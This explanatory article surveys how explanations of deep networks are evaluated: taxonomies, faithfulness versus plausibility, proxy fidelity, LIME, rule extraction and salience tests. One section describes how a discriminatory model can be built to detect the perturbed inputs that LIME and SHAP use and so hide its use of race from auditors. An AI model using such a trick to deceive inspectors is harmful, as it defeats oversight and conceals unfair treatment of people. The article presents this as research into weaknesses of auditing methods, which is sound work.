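# How explanations of deep networks are evaluated: tests of processing, representation and self-explanation

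## Three kinds of explanation and the tests proposed for them

A deep network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units (neurons, or channels in networks for images). A unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and other learned numbers are the network's parameters, which are the same for every input once training ends. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are called activations. In a classifier, the final layer's activations are scores for each possible label.

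Anyone who has the network can print all the arithmetic it performs, but there is too much for a person to check. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image-classification network with about 50 million parameters, which carries out about 10 billion operations to label a single picture. Checking one operation per second would take more than three hundred years and would show only that the arithmetic was correct. An explanation of a network is any description, such as a picture, a simpler model, a diagram or a text, that someone offers to account for the network's behaviour or contents. Because an explanation has to leave out nearly all the detail, evaluating it means finding out whether what remains is true of the network and whether a person can understand it.

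### Processing, representation and self-explanation

Gilpin and colleagues at MIT sorted explanations by what they describe. An explanation of processing gives the reason a particular input led to a particular output. They compare it to explaining an ordinary program's execution trace, the record of the steps it took on one run. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, and they compare it to explaining a program's data structures, the tables and lists that hold the data it is working on. Explanation-producing systems are networks built or trained to make their own behaviour easier to interpret. The group gave no program analogy for these. The nearest would be a program that writes its own log, which contains only what someone programmed it to record.

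Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "cardinal". A salience map explains the processing by scoring how much each part of the photograph influenced the label, and here the crest and the beak might score high. Network Dissection explains representation by comparing the places where a channel responds with regions that people have labelled by concept. It might find a channel in a late layer that responds to birds' heads, but this finding describes the network in general and does not show whether the channel affected the label for this photograph. For an explanation-producing system, the designers would add a sentence generator and train it on explanations written by people, so that the label comes with a sentence such as "this is a cardinal because it has a red crest and a black face".

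The boundaries between the three kinds are less clear than the example suggests. Gilpin and colleagues also class as explanation-producing the networks that use attention, a mechanism of learned weights that controls how much of each part of the input reaches later stages. These weights show where information passes, which is a fact about processing, though nobody trains them to inform a reader. The same group includes networks trained to have disentangled representations, in which each internal dimension stands for one independent factor, such as size or colour, and this is a matter of representation. The scheme therefore sorts explanations both by what they describe and by how they come about. The paper's summary table even lists human evaluation, which is a test, among the explanation-producing methods.

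A follow-up is more useful on what each kind is good for. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, listed the questions that each kind can and cannot answer:

| Kind of explanation | Question it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Why did these parts of the input matter most? What would change the output? |
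| Representation | What information does the network contain? | Why does that information matter for the output? How did the network learn it? |
| Explanation-producing | How can the network account for a given output? | What information contributed to the output? What would yield a different one? |

The generated sentences in the table's last row have the form that people want from an answer, but the follow-up paper lists "what information contributed" among the things people cannot learn from them. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know which attribute decided the matter and what would change the result, such as earning $1,000 more a month. Gilpin, Testart and their colleagues call explanations of this sort, meant for people without technical training, "outside" explanations. They judged that the methods of the time mostly gave "inside" explanations, which are useful to developers. The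 table describes only those methods, so its gaps are not limits in principle. Counterfactual explanations, which are found by searching for the smallest change to an input that alters the decision, directly address one of the open questions.

### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. Interpretability is how easily a person can understand the explanation. It depends on the person, because the explanation has to be simple enough for them and use vocabulary that is meaningful to them. Completeness is how accurately the explanation describes the network's operation. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the network's behaviour in more situations.

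Interpretability and completeness usually trade off. The full printout of parameters and operations is complete but would take three hundred years to read, while "It looks at the beak" is easy to understand but predicts very little. There is usually a range between these extremes, as with a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) built to imitate the classifier. A tree with four questions fits on a slide but will get many of the network's decisions wrong, while one with four thousand may follow the network closely but is too long for anyone to read. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a method along the whole curve from greatest interpretability to greatest completeness, rather than at a single point. For the tree, this means plotting agreement with the network against the number of questions, because a method that does better than another at four questions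 may do worse at forty.

The advice presumes that an explanation has an adjustable setting. Trees have one, and so does LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input. LIME's setting is the number of input features in the small model. It is harder to identify such a setting for a generated sentence, because a longer sentence can be just as wrong as a short one.

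Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning from Bernease Herman that people prefer simpler descriptions, so a laboratory guided by people's ratings may end up with persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Gilpin's group considers it "fundamentally unethical" to show users a simplified description to raise their trust when those users cannot understand its limits.

The word "completeness" did not catch on in this sense. The follow-up paper already defines it as being true to the model, which is slightly different because a true statement about how the model handled one photograph may not help anyone anticipate how it will handle the next. Most later authors write "faithfulness". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace that term to 1985 and find roughly the same idea under the names fidelity, accountability, descriptive accuracy and trustworthiness,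 among others. Readers comparing papers have to check which property each author measured.

### Four tests, and which kind gets which

Most of the work that Gilpin and colleagues surveyed used one of four tests. The most direct is completeness compared to the original model, which works when the explanation can itself be run. If the explanation is a decision tree that imitates the network, for example, the researcher gives both the same photographs and counts how often they agree.

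Many explanations predict no label, so there are no predictions to count, and researchers instead measure completeness on a substitute task. A salience map, for example, is meant to show how sensitive the output is to each part of an image. Researchers can measure that sensitivity directly by covering each part in turn and recording how much the output changes, then score the map by how well it agrees with the measurements. For a layer or a unit, the substitute is usually a new problem, such as testing whether a simple classifier that sees only the layer's activations can tell one species of bird from another, or whether a channel detects heads.

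A third test is whether an explanation can detect a biased model. The researcher takes networks known to rely on some pattern and others known to ignore it, and checks whether the explanation distinguishes them. In their follow-up paper, Gilpin and colleagues cite a practical example of such bias, a breast-cancer classifier that scored very well by learning to recognise the scanner's resolution.

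Finally, human evaluation covers several kinds of test. People can rate how reasonable an explanation seems, meaning how well it matches their expectations. They can also use the explanation to try to predict the network's behaviour or to look for a bias.

The MIT group assigned two tests to each kind of explanation. Explanations of processing should be evaluated for completeness to the model and completeness on a substitute task. Explanations of representation should be evaluated on a substitute task and on the detection of biases. Explanation-producing systems should be evaluated by humans and on the detection of biases.

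Under this assignment of tests, only explanations of processing are tested directly against the network's own decisions. Generated sentences, which read most like answers, get no completeness test, and bias detection is the only proposed check that could expose a sentence unconnected to the decision. Gilpin and colleagues recognized part of this problem, noting that a reasonable sentence can accompany a decision made by unreasonable rules. For disentangled representations, they mention a firmer test, in which researchers generate artificial data from factors they chose and check whether the network's internal dimensions recover those factors.

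They considered explanations of representation the hardest to evaluate, and gave this as the main reason their survey had found fewer methods of that kind than of the other two. They wrote that user studies are not always appropriate for these explanations, and that numerical demonstrations, such as showing that performance improves or worsens when one adds or removes a representation, are difficult to carry out. The cardinal example shows why. "This channel responds to heads" does not predict a label for any photograph, so a researcher cannot check it against the network's decisions, and a member of the public has no way to tell whether it is reasonable.

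The shortage of methods has since ended. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 31% covered concept-based explanations, which describe a network in terms of higher-level properties found in its activations, and 18% covered salience maps and similar scores. The figures are rough because the categories overlap and the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. Tests for concept explanations have developed more slowly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of metrics that need no human participants, found 25 groups of metrics applicable to scores for parts of an input, but only 6 with documented use on concept explanations. The difficulty that the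 MIT group named in 2018 therefore seems to have been real, although it did not stop people from producing these explanations.

### Who takes part in the test

A year before the MIT taxonomy, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations differently, into three grades based on whether people take part and how close the task is to real use.

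Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenter compares how much it helps them with how much an explanation written by another human would. This is expensive, but it directly tests what the system is for.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experiments. In the first, participants choose the better of two explanations. In the second, they receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the third, they also see the output and say how the input would have to change to produce a different one.

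Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as the sparsity of a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once studies with people have shown that the property is a good proxy. Their general rule is that the claim should match the type of evaluation. A researcher who has measured only sparsity may claim that the model is sparser, but does not yet know whether it will help doctors make fewer mistakes.

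The two schemes classify tests in different ways. Counting how often a decision tree agrees with a network is a functionally-grounded test. Bias detection can belong to any of the three grades, depending on whether it is done with a formula, by a student or by an auditor. Neither scheme by itself settles whether success in tests with people shows that an explanation is true.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. They argue against asking people to judge faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. In that case, a plausible but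 unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

An explanation can improve people's performance on a real task without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions. Such a system could pass an application-grounded evaluation with real experts, and it would be useful for warning them of errors, but its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

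In the MIT group's fourth test, rating an explanation's reasonableness measures its plausibility, while having people predict the model's output from the explanation is closer to a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this prediction task as a way to turn an explanation into decisions that can be compared with the model's.

They also dug out what researchers were taking for granted when they tested faithfulness, and found three assumptions:

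- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that gives different explanations for two models with identical decisions therefore fails.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then stay much the same when the input barely changes and the output holds.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. This licenses the common test of deleting the highlighted parts to see whether the output changes.

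All three assumptions are open to doubt. The first is doubtful because two programs can sort every list identically using quite different algorithms. Jacovi and Goldberg say that they do not necessarily endorse the third, and they leave the debate over validity to later work. They objected that researchers mostly used such assumptions to find one counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it must deviate from the model on some inputs, and a persistent search will always find a counterexample. They would rather evaluate faithfulness by degree, asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

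### How far the measurements are standardised

Dembinsky and colleagues collected more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, including variants, from the 362 publications that proposed them, and merged them into 41 groups. They sorted the groups by seven properties, including parsimony, plausibility and fidelity (their word for faithfulness). Eighteen groups directly target fidelity, which is good evidence that researchers think it is important but have not agreed how to measure it. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, and only two groups have documented use on natural-language explanations.

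The most popular group of tests, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known answer, often a person's annotation of the parts of the input that ought to matter. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that agreement with such annotations tends to reflect an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model, so a faithful explanation of a model that reasons oddly will score badly.

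The choice of metric for a property can determine which explanation scores better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three standard measures, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both use the words an explanation picks out as important. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only those words remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those words are deleted, and a large fall is good. Suppose a model gives the film review "not good, never great" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and needs one negation and one word of praise to reach that score. Explanation A picks "not" and "good", while explanation B picks "not" and "never". A does better on sufficiency because its words alone keep the score at 0.9, but B does better on comprehensiveness because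 deleting its words removes both negations and lowers the score, whereas deleting A's words leaves "never great" and the score stays at 0.9.

| | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "not", "good" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B: "not", "never" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Sufficiency ranks A higher because A is enough for the verdict, and comprehensiveness ranks B higher because B contains what is necessary for it. Both measures are working correctly, but "faithful" does not specify which of these an explanation has to supply. Shanklin and colleagues infer that the requirement is incompletely specified, and that an evaluator has to justify the missing choices from the use at hand: which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine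 the results. Metrics also disagree in ordinary benchmarks. *DocXEval (2026)*, which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, reports two faithfulness metrics whose rankings of the methods showed no correlation with those of the other metrics.

Practice is even less rigorous. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study. The same researchers surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and nearly a quarter had either skipped the question of faithfulness or assumed the answer. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more likely to reply, in which case the survey may understate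 the problem.

Official standards have begun to appear, including a technical specification on explainability from ISO/IEC (2025) that describes approaches and gives guidance on where they apply. In its introduction, ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. For claims about a network's internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an evaluation framework with five dimensions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose adding a different kind of criterion, how much an explanation enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

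Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, have a more modest aim. They reviewed eleven surveys and found the same faults recurring: authors introduce metrics without declaring which property they target, omit the setting in which the results hold, seldom test a metric's stability, ignore disagreements with other metrics, and often supply no code. They propose that each new metric come with a four-section form covering what the metric measures and at which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's grades, the setting and assumptions, the evidence for its validity, and its relation to other metrics. They acknowledge that the form cannot settle which properties explanations ought to have. Its best entry is "gaming risk", where the author must describe how a method could score well without being any better. They complete this entry for a common test that deletes the pixels an explanation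 ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A method can do well on that test by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, because the damage itself lowers the network's confidence.

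## How closely a simpler model imitates the network

The most direct of the MIT group's tests compares an explanation's outputs with the network's. It applies to proxy models, which are simpler models that researchers build to imitate a network. Most papers on proxies call the agreement between the two models' outputs "fidelity". Gilpin and colleagues find the approach attractive because researchers can compare methods on fidelity and complexity. However, different ways of measuring agreement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proxy.

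### A proxy for a network with two features

Suppose a bank's network scores how likely a payment is to be fraudulent from two features: *a* is 1 if the payment comes from a new device and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 1 if the money goes to a new recipient and 0 otherwise. The bank fits a linear proxy to the network, weighting all four possible inputs equally, and the best fit is −0.05 + 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*.

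| Device | Recipient | Network's score | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| New | Known | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Known | New | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| New | New | 0.9 | 0.75 |

If the bank blocks payments that score above 0.5, the network and the proxy both block only the last one, so their labels agree on 100% of the payments. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.3, the network still blocks only that payment but the proxy blocks three. Agreement drops to 50%, although neither model has changed.

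The bank could compare the scores instead of the labels. A common measure is R², which is 1 when the proxy matches the network's scores exactly. It compares the proxy's squared errors with those from always guessing the network's average score, here 0.35. The proxy's squared errors add up to 0.09 and those of the constant guess to 0.41, so R² is 1 − 0.09/0.41, or about 0.78.

The proxy misses the interaction between the features, which can't be seen from either the 100% or the 0.78. In the network, a new device adds 0.1 to the score if the recipient is known and 0.7 if the recipient is new. In the proxy, it adds 0.4 either way. A customer with a blocked payment might ask what would have happened if she had used her old phone. Her score would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.35 in the proxy, but from 0.9 to 0.2 in the network. With one extra term, the proxy becomes 0.1 + 0.1*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.6*ab*,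 which reproduces all four scores exactly. A bank doesn't need the extra term if it only wants to predict which payments the network will block at 0.5, but the customer needs it to get an accurate answer to her question.

Label agreement also overstates how well a proxy imitates the network when one answer is much more common than the other. If only one payment in a hundred has both a new device and a new recipient, a proxy that never blocks anything will agree with the network 99% of the time. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) proposes a score that accounts for this. It divides the proxy's average squared disagreement with the network by that of a stated reference predictor, then subtracts the result from 1. A proxy that does as well as the reference scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. R² is the special case in which the reference always predicts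 the network's average output.

### LIME and fidelity near one input

A linear proxy for an entire image classifier would be hopeless. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore designed LIME to imitate a model near one input at a time. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cardinal", LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels, and make many copies of it with random patches greyed out.
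2. Run the network on every copy and record the probability it gives to "cardinal".
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original photograph.
4. Choose a small number of patches, K, and fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which of those patches are visible.

Formally, LIME looks for the proxy *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the network, L is the local error and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The local error is the sum, over all the altered copies *z*, of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))². Here *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in *z*. The weight π(*z*) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω could be any measure of complexity, but Ribeiro and colleagues make it a hard limit: zero for a proxy with at most K features,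 and infinite for a larger one. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so LIME first picks K patches with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those patches by least squares.

The person running LIME chooses σ, and the choice can change the explanation. In the bank example, the payment has a new device and a new recipient. If σ is very large, all four inputs count about equally and each feature gets a weight of 0.4, as before. If σ is so small that the input differing in both features hardly counts, the fit approaches −0.5 + 0.7*a* + 0.7*b*. This formula gives the correct scores for the payment and its two nearest neighbours, but it gives a payment with a known device and recipient a score of −0.5 instead of 0.1. The customer who asks about her old phone needs the weight of 0.7, because changing only the device lowers her payment's score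 by that amount.

Ribeiro and colleagues call agreement near the explained input local fidelity. They note that it does not imply global fidelity, since a feature can matter for one input and not in general. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this holds only if the proxy is accurate everywhere, not just on average. Burger showed the difference with a small network trained to separate two interleaved crescents of points. For each of 50 points where the network gave the two classes almost equal probability, Burger fitted a logistic regression, a linear model with its output squeezed between 0 and 1, to the network's behaviour in the surrounding area. On fresh samples from the same area, the average squared disagreement was 0.054 overall but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the samples fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall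 average. The proxy's skill relative to a constant guess was 0.74 overall and 0.26 nearby. A single average is therefore poor evidence about the input being explained. Burger chose difficult points and did not use LIME's weighting by nearness, so these figures do not estimate LIME's own error.

One remedy is to report more than the average. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends stating how the neighbourhood is defined, what fraction of test cases have an acceptable local fit, and where local and global proxies disagree.

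Ribeiro and colleagues originally tested LIME on models for which they knew which words mattered. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is strong evidence that LIME can find the right features when a model uses few of them in a simple way, but deep networks don't usually work that way. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear proxy. LIME can also fail because of the choice of patches. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, greying out patches will not explain why.

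### Decision trees and extracted rules

A decision tree can represent interactions that a linear model misses. Researchers build these trees from a network in two ways. "Pedagogical" methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, labeling many examples with the network's answers and training a tree on them. "Decompositional" methods also use the network's internal activations.

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended a decompositional method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with several. DeepRED first trains a decision tree to predict the network's label from the activations of the last hidden layer. That tree contains tests such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". For each test, DeepRED trains another tree to predict the result from the activations one layer earlier, and so on back to the input. It then turns the trees into if-then rules, substitutes each layer's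 rules into the next, and deletes conditions that are redundant or impossible to satisfy. The final rules predict labels directly from inputs.

Zilke and colleagues scored the rules on fidelity (the share of matching labels) and size (the total number of conditions). They compared DeepRED with a pedagogical method that used the same tree-learning algorithm. DeepRED did best on a small network they had built by hand to compute parity, which is whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, while the pedagogical method never did better than guessing. Parity is hard to learn from examples because changing any single input flips the answer, so DeepRED gained a lot from using information inside the network.

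However, the perfect rule set had 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in all. No rule set of this form can compute parity with fewer, so the length is due to the type of proxy, not DeepRED's search. The methods were also compared on two artificial problems with five inputs. DeepRED found better and much shorter rules for the problem whose underlying function compared one input with another, which is awkward for a tree to represent. The pedagogical method did better on the other, whose function a tree could represent easily.

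DeepRED also needed a lot of memory and time. About 46% of the runs failed because they exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. For a network that recognised handwritten digits from 784 pixels, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and they did so only because the researchers had first removed inputs that the network did not need. The problem comes from the substitution step, which can greatly increase the number of rules. If a rule has five conditions and DeepRED finds ten ways to satisfy each, merging them can produce 100,000 rules.

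*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially. ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the final label from each hidden layer, then learns directly from the inputs when all the conditions of a rule hold together. In the paper's experiments, its rules were more accurate and easier to understand than those of DeepRED and an optimised version of DeepRED, and took far less computation to extract.

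All of these scores come from a finite set of examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this empirical fidelity with the stricter requirement that the proxy match the original model's output on every input in the domain, and notes that there are options in between. Checking all 256 inputs is easy for the parity network, but checking every possible photograph is impossible, so the choice of test inputs matters a great deal.

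### Perturbed inputs and models built to fool the test

LIME probes a model by altering its inputs, and the altered inputs, such as a photograph with grey holes in it, may be nothing like those the model receives in use. The problem is easier to measure in tables of personal data. Burger took five numerical features from US census records and added random noise to them, as some local methods do. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. If someone has no gains and no losses, symmetrical noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference, but resampling from similar real people produced no impossible records.

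LIME's standard sampler did much better in another of Burger's experiments, which left out capital gains and losses. Only 0.2% of its records were impossible, but a detector flagged 36% of them as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. To test whether the sampling method affects the explanation, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the same experiment, and scored each proxy on the 50 most similar real records not used to fit it. Shuffling feature values among the sampled records barely changed the proxies' fidelity, but it changed which feature had the largest weight in 16% to 20% of cases. Drawing a second sample in the same way changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Someone who wants to know the main reason for a decision may therefore get different answers from proxies that imitate the model equally well.

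Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type defines importance through its own assumptions, which for LIME include the distribution of altered inputs. They think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. This seems right if nobody has said what the explanation is for. But if the purpose is to find out how a model treats real people, some choices of inputs are plainly worse than others.

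*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how badly such a choice can go wrong. SHAP also fits a linear model to altered inputs, but it takes its weights from game theory, so that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. The researchers imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will inspect it with one of these methods. Using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a model that labelled defendants high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered ones, and combined it with the discriminatory model. The combined model used race when the detector judged a record to be real, and an invented feature uncorrelated with race when it judged the record to be altered.

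LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, even though the combined model made exactly the same decisions about them as the openly racist one. In one example, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It displaced race from first place for 84% of defendants, and the combined model agreed with the racist one on 91%. The attack depends on a good detector, particularly against LIME, which was very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was above 0.8.

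A fidelity score computed on LIME's own altered records would not have exposed the trick, because the combined model uses the invented feature on those records and a proxy that also uses it would score very well. On real defendants, the same proxy would agree with the model about as often as expected by chance. Scoring proxies on real records held out from the fitting, as Burger did, is good statistical practice and also helps guard against this trick.

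Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on the Florida data and got nearly identical results. They also tried multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination held up until the detector reached an F1 of about 0.75, and then got worse more gradually than LIME alone. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the detectors were built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. As the authors acknowledge, a fair comparison would need a detector aimed at the combined method.

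### What equal outputs leave open

Gilpin and colleagues class proxies as explanations of processing, which they liken to a record of the steps a program took. Yet they also describe these explanations as "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes", and then say researchers should evaluate proxies on their faithfulness to the original model. The two statements are compatible if faithfulness means only that the proxy lets people anticipate the network's outputs, which is close to how they define completeness. But then the comparison with a record of steps doesn't hold, because the test doesn't compare the proxy's own steps with the network's.

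DeepRED's parity rules have perfect fidelity to the network but describe an entirely different process. The network combines its eight inputs in stages, through layers that narrow to four units and then two. The rules list the 128 input combinations for which the answer is yes. Although DeepRED looked inside the network to find the rules, its final merging step removes every mention of a hidden unit.

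The difference in process can matter in practice. Suppose the bank has two candidate networks for scoring payments. One computes 0.1 + 0.1*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.6*ab*. The other adds the two features and converts totals of 0, 1 and 2 into scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The networks agree on all four inputs, so any proxy has the same fidelity to both. Then a software error records a new device as 2 instead of 1 on a payment to a known recipient. The first network scores the payment 0.3, and the second scores it 0.9 because the features total 2.

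Matching outputs show that a proxy works the same way as the network only if we accept the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. If the outputs differ, however, the proxy cannot be an exact account of what the network computes. To find out which of two processes a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the output responds as expected. A proxy that matches only the outputs can still be useful. For example, a regulator who wants to know which applicants a network will reject may need only a proxy with high fidelity on realistic applications.

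A proxy can also miss what makes a network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear proxy to the network's predictions. The proxy matched the network well, with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the proxy only 0.67, which was worse than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model. The ordinary model was expected to do better than the proxy because it was fitted directly to the real costs. But the proxy's large drop in accuracy relative to the network suggests that the 8% of variation it failed to capture included much of what the network had learned beyond linear relationships. As Eshbaugh says, fidelity measures agreement with the model, and a faithful proxy should copy the model's mistakes too, so high fidelity doesn't show that a proxy describes the world accurately.

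The same question arises when researchers study one language model to understand another. Companies that sell access to their best models seldom reveal the internals, so outside researchers often study open models and hope that the findings carry over. The open model is itself a large network, and it was not trained to imitate the target. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this approach with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They gave each model yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". They then deleted single sentences or words and measured how much the preference changed. For each pair of models, they calculated how much of the variation in one model's results could be explained by a linear function of the other's. The median was 72% for the original preferences, but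 only 45% for the changes caused by deleting sentences and 17% for those caused by deleting words.

Part of the gap arises because any two competent models will lean towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others, which alone makes their answers correlate. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that models agree on answers while disagreeing about the reasons. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 50% for answers and 43% for sentence effects. For "no" questions they were 41% and 43%, so the gap disappeared. Agreement about sentences is still modest, since the researchers estimate that it could have reached at least 91% if random noise were the only limit.

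A stand-in can also work well in some cases, which the average does not show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to guess which sentence in a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. In the third of cases where one part of the text most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on word overlap. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not help distinguish the good cases from the bad. The method also needs the target model's output probabilities, which the Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide, so the researchers had to leave those models out.

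## Whether a salience map matches measured sensitivity

Unlike a proxy, a salience map makes no predictions that researchers can compare with the network's, but they can check its scores against the brute-force measurement of sensitivity that Gilpin and colleagues described. If a bird's crest scores higher than a patch of sky, hiding the crest should change the output more. The result depends on how much of the input the researcher hides at once and what replaces it, and many disputes about these tests are really about those two choices.

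### Occlusion and sensitivity-n

The brute-force measurement is called occlusion, because the researcher hides each part of the image in turn with a grey patch. For a single feature *i*, such as a pixel, the measured sensitivity is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* set to 0)

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output for the label. These measurements form a salience map themselves, but a slow one. Most faster methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when each input value changes by a tiny amount. A network can compute the gradient for all its inputs in a single backward pass.

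Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the occlusion map changes with the size of the patch. In their example, it picked out the main subject only when the patches were large. They proposed a condition, sensitivity-*n*, that covers removals of any size. A map satisfies it if, for every set *A* of *n* features,

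sum of the scores in *A* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with all the features in *A* set to 0)

Occluding one feature at a time satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they studied satisfies sensitivity-*n* for every *n*, unless the network behaves linearly. A map gives each feature only one number, so it cannot record how features interact.

They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input and each value of *n*, they drew 100 random sets of *n* features and correlated the summed scores with the measured falls in output. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset, with *n* running from 1 to about 80% of the features. One-at-a-time occlusion did best at *n* = 1, but in every experiment its correlation declined steadily as *n* grew. Integrated gradients, described below, better captured the effect of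 removing many features together. On a shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods did almost perfectly, because each word contributed to the output nearly independently of the others.

The test has some limitations. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score in a map doesn't change the result. The test also hides random sets of pixels, which are scattered across the image and seldom cover a whole object.

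Redundancy causes a deeper problem. Suppose a photograph shows a cardinal's crest and its reflection in a pond, and the network's output is max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is 1 if the crest is visible and *b* is 1 if the reflection is visible. Hiding either one alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both patches a score of 0, the same as the sky, although hiding both makes the output fall to 0. No map can satisfy both sensitivity-1, which requires both scores to be 0, and sensitivity-2, which requires them to add up to 1.

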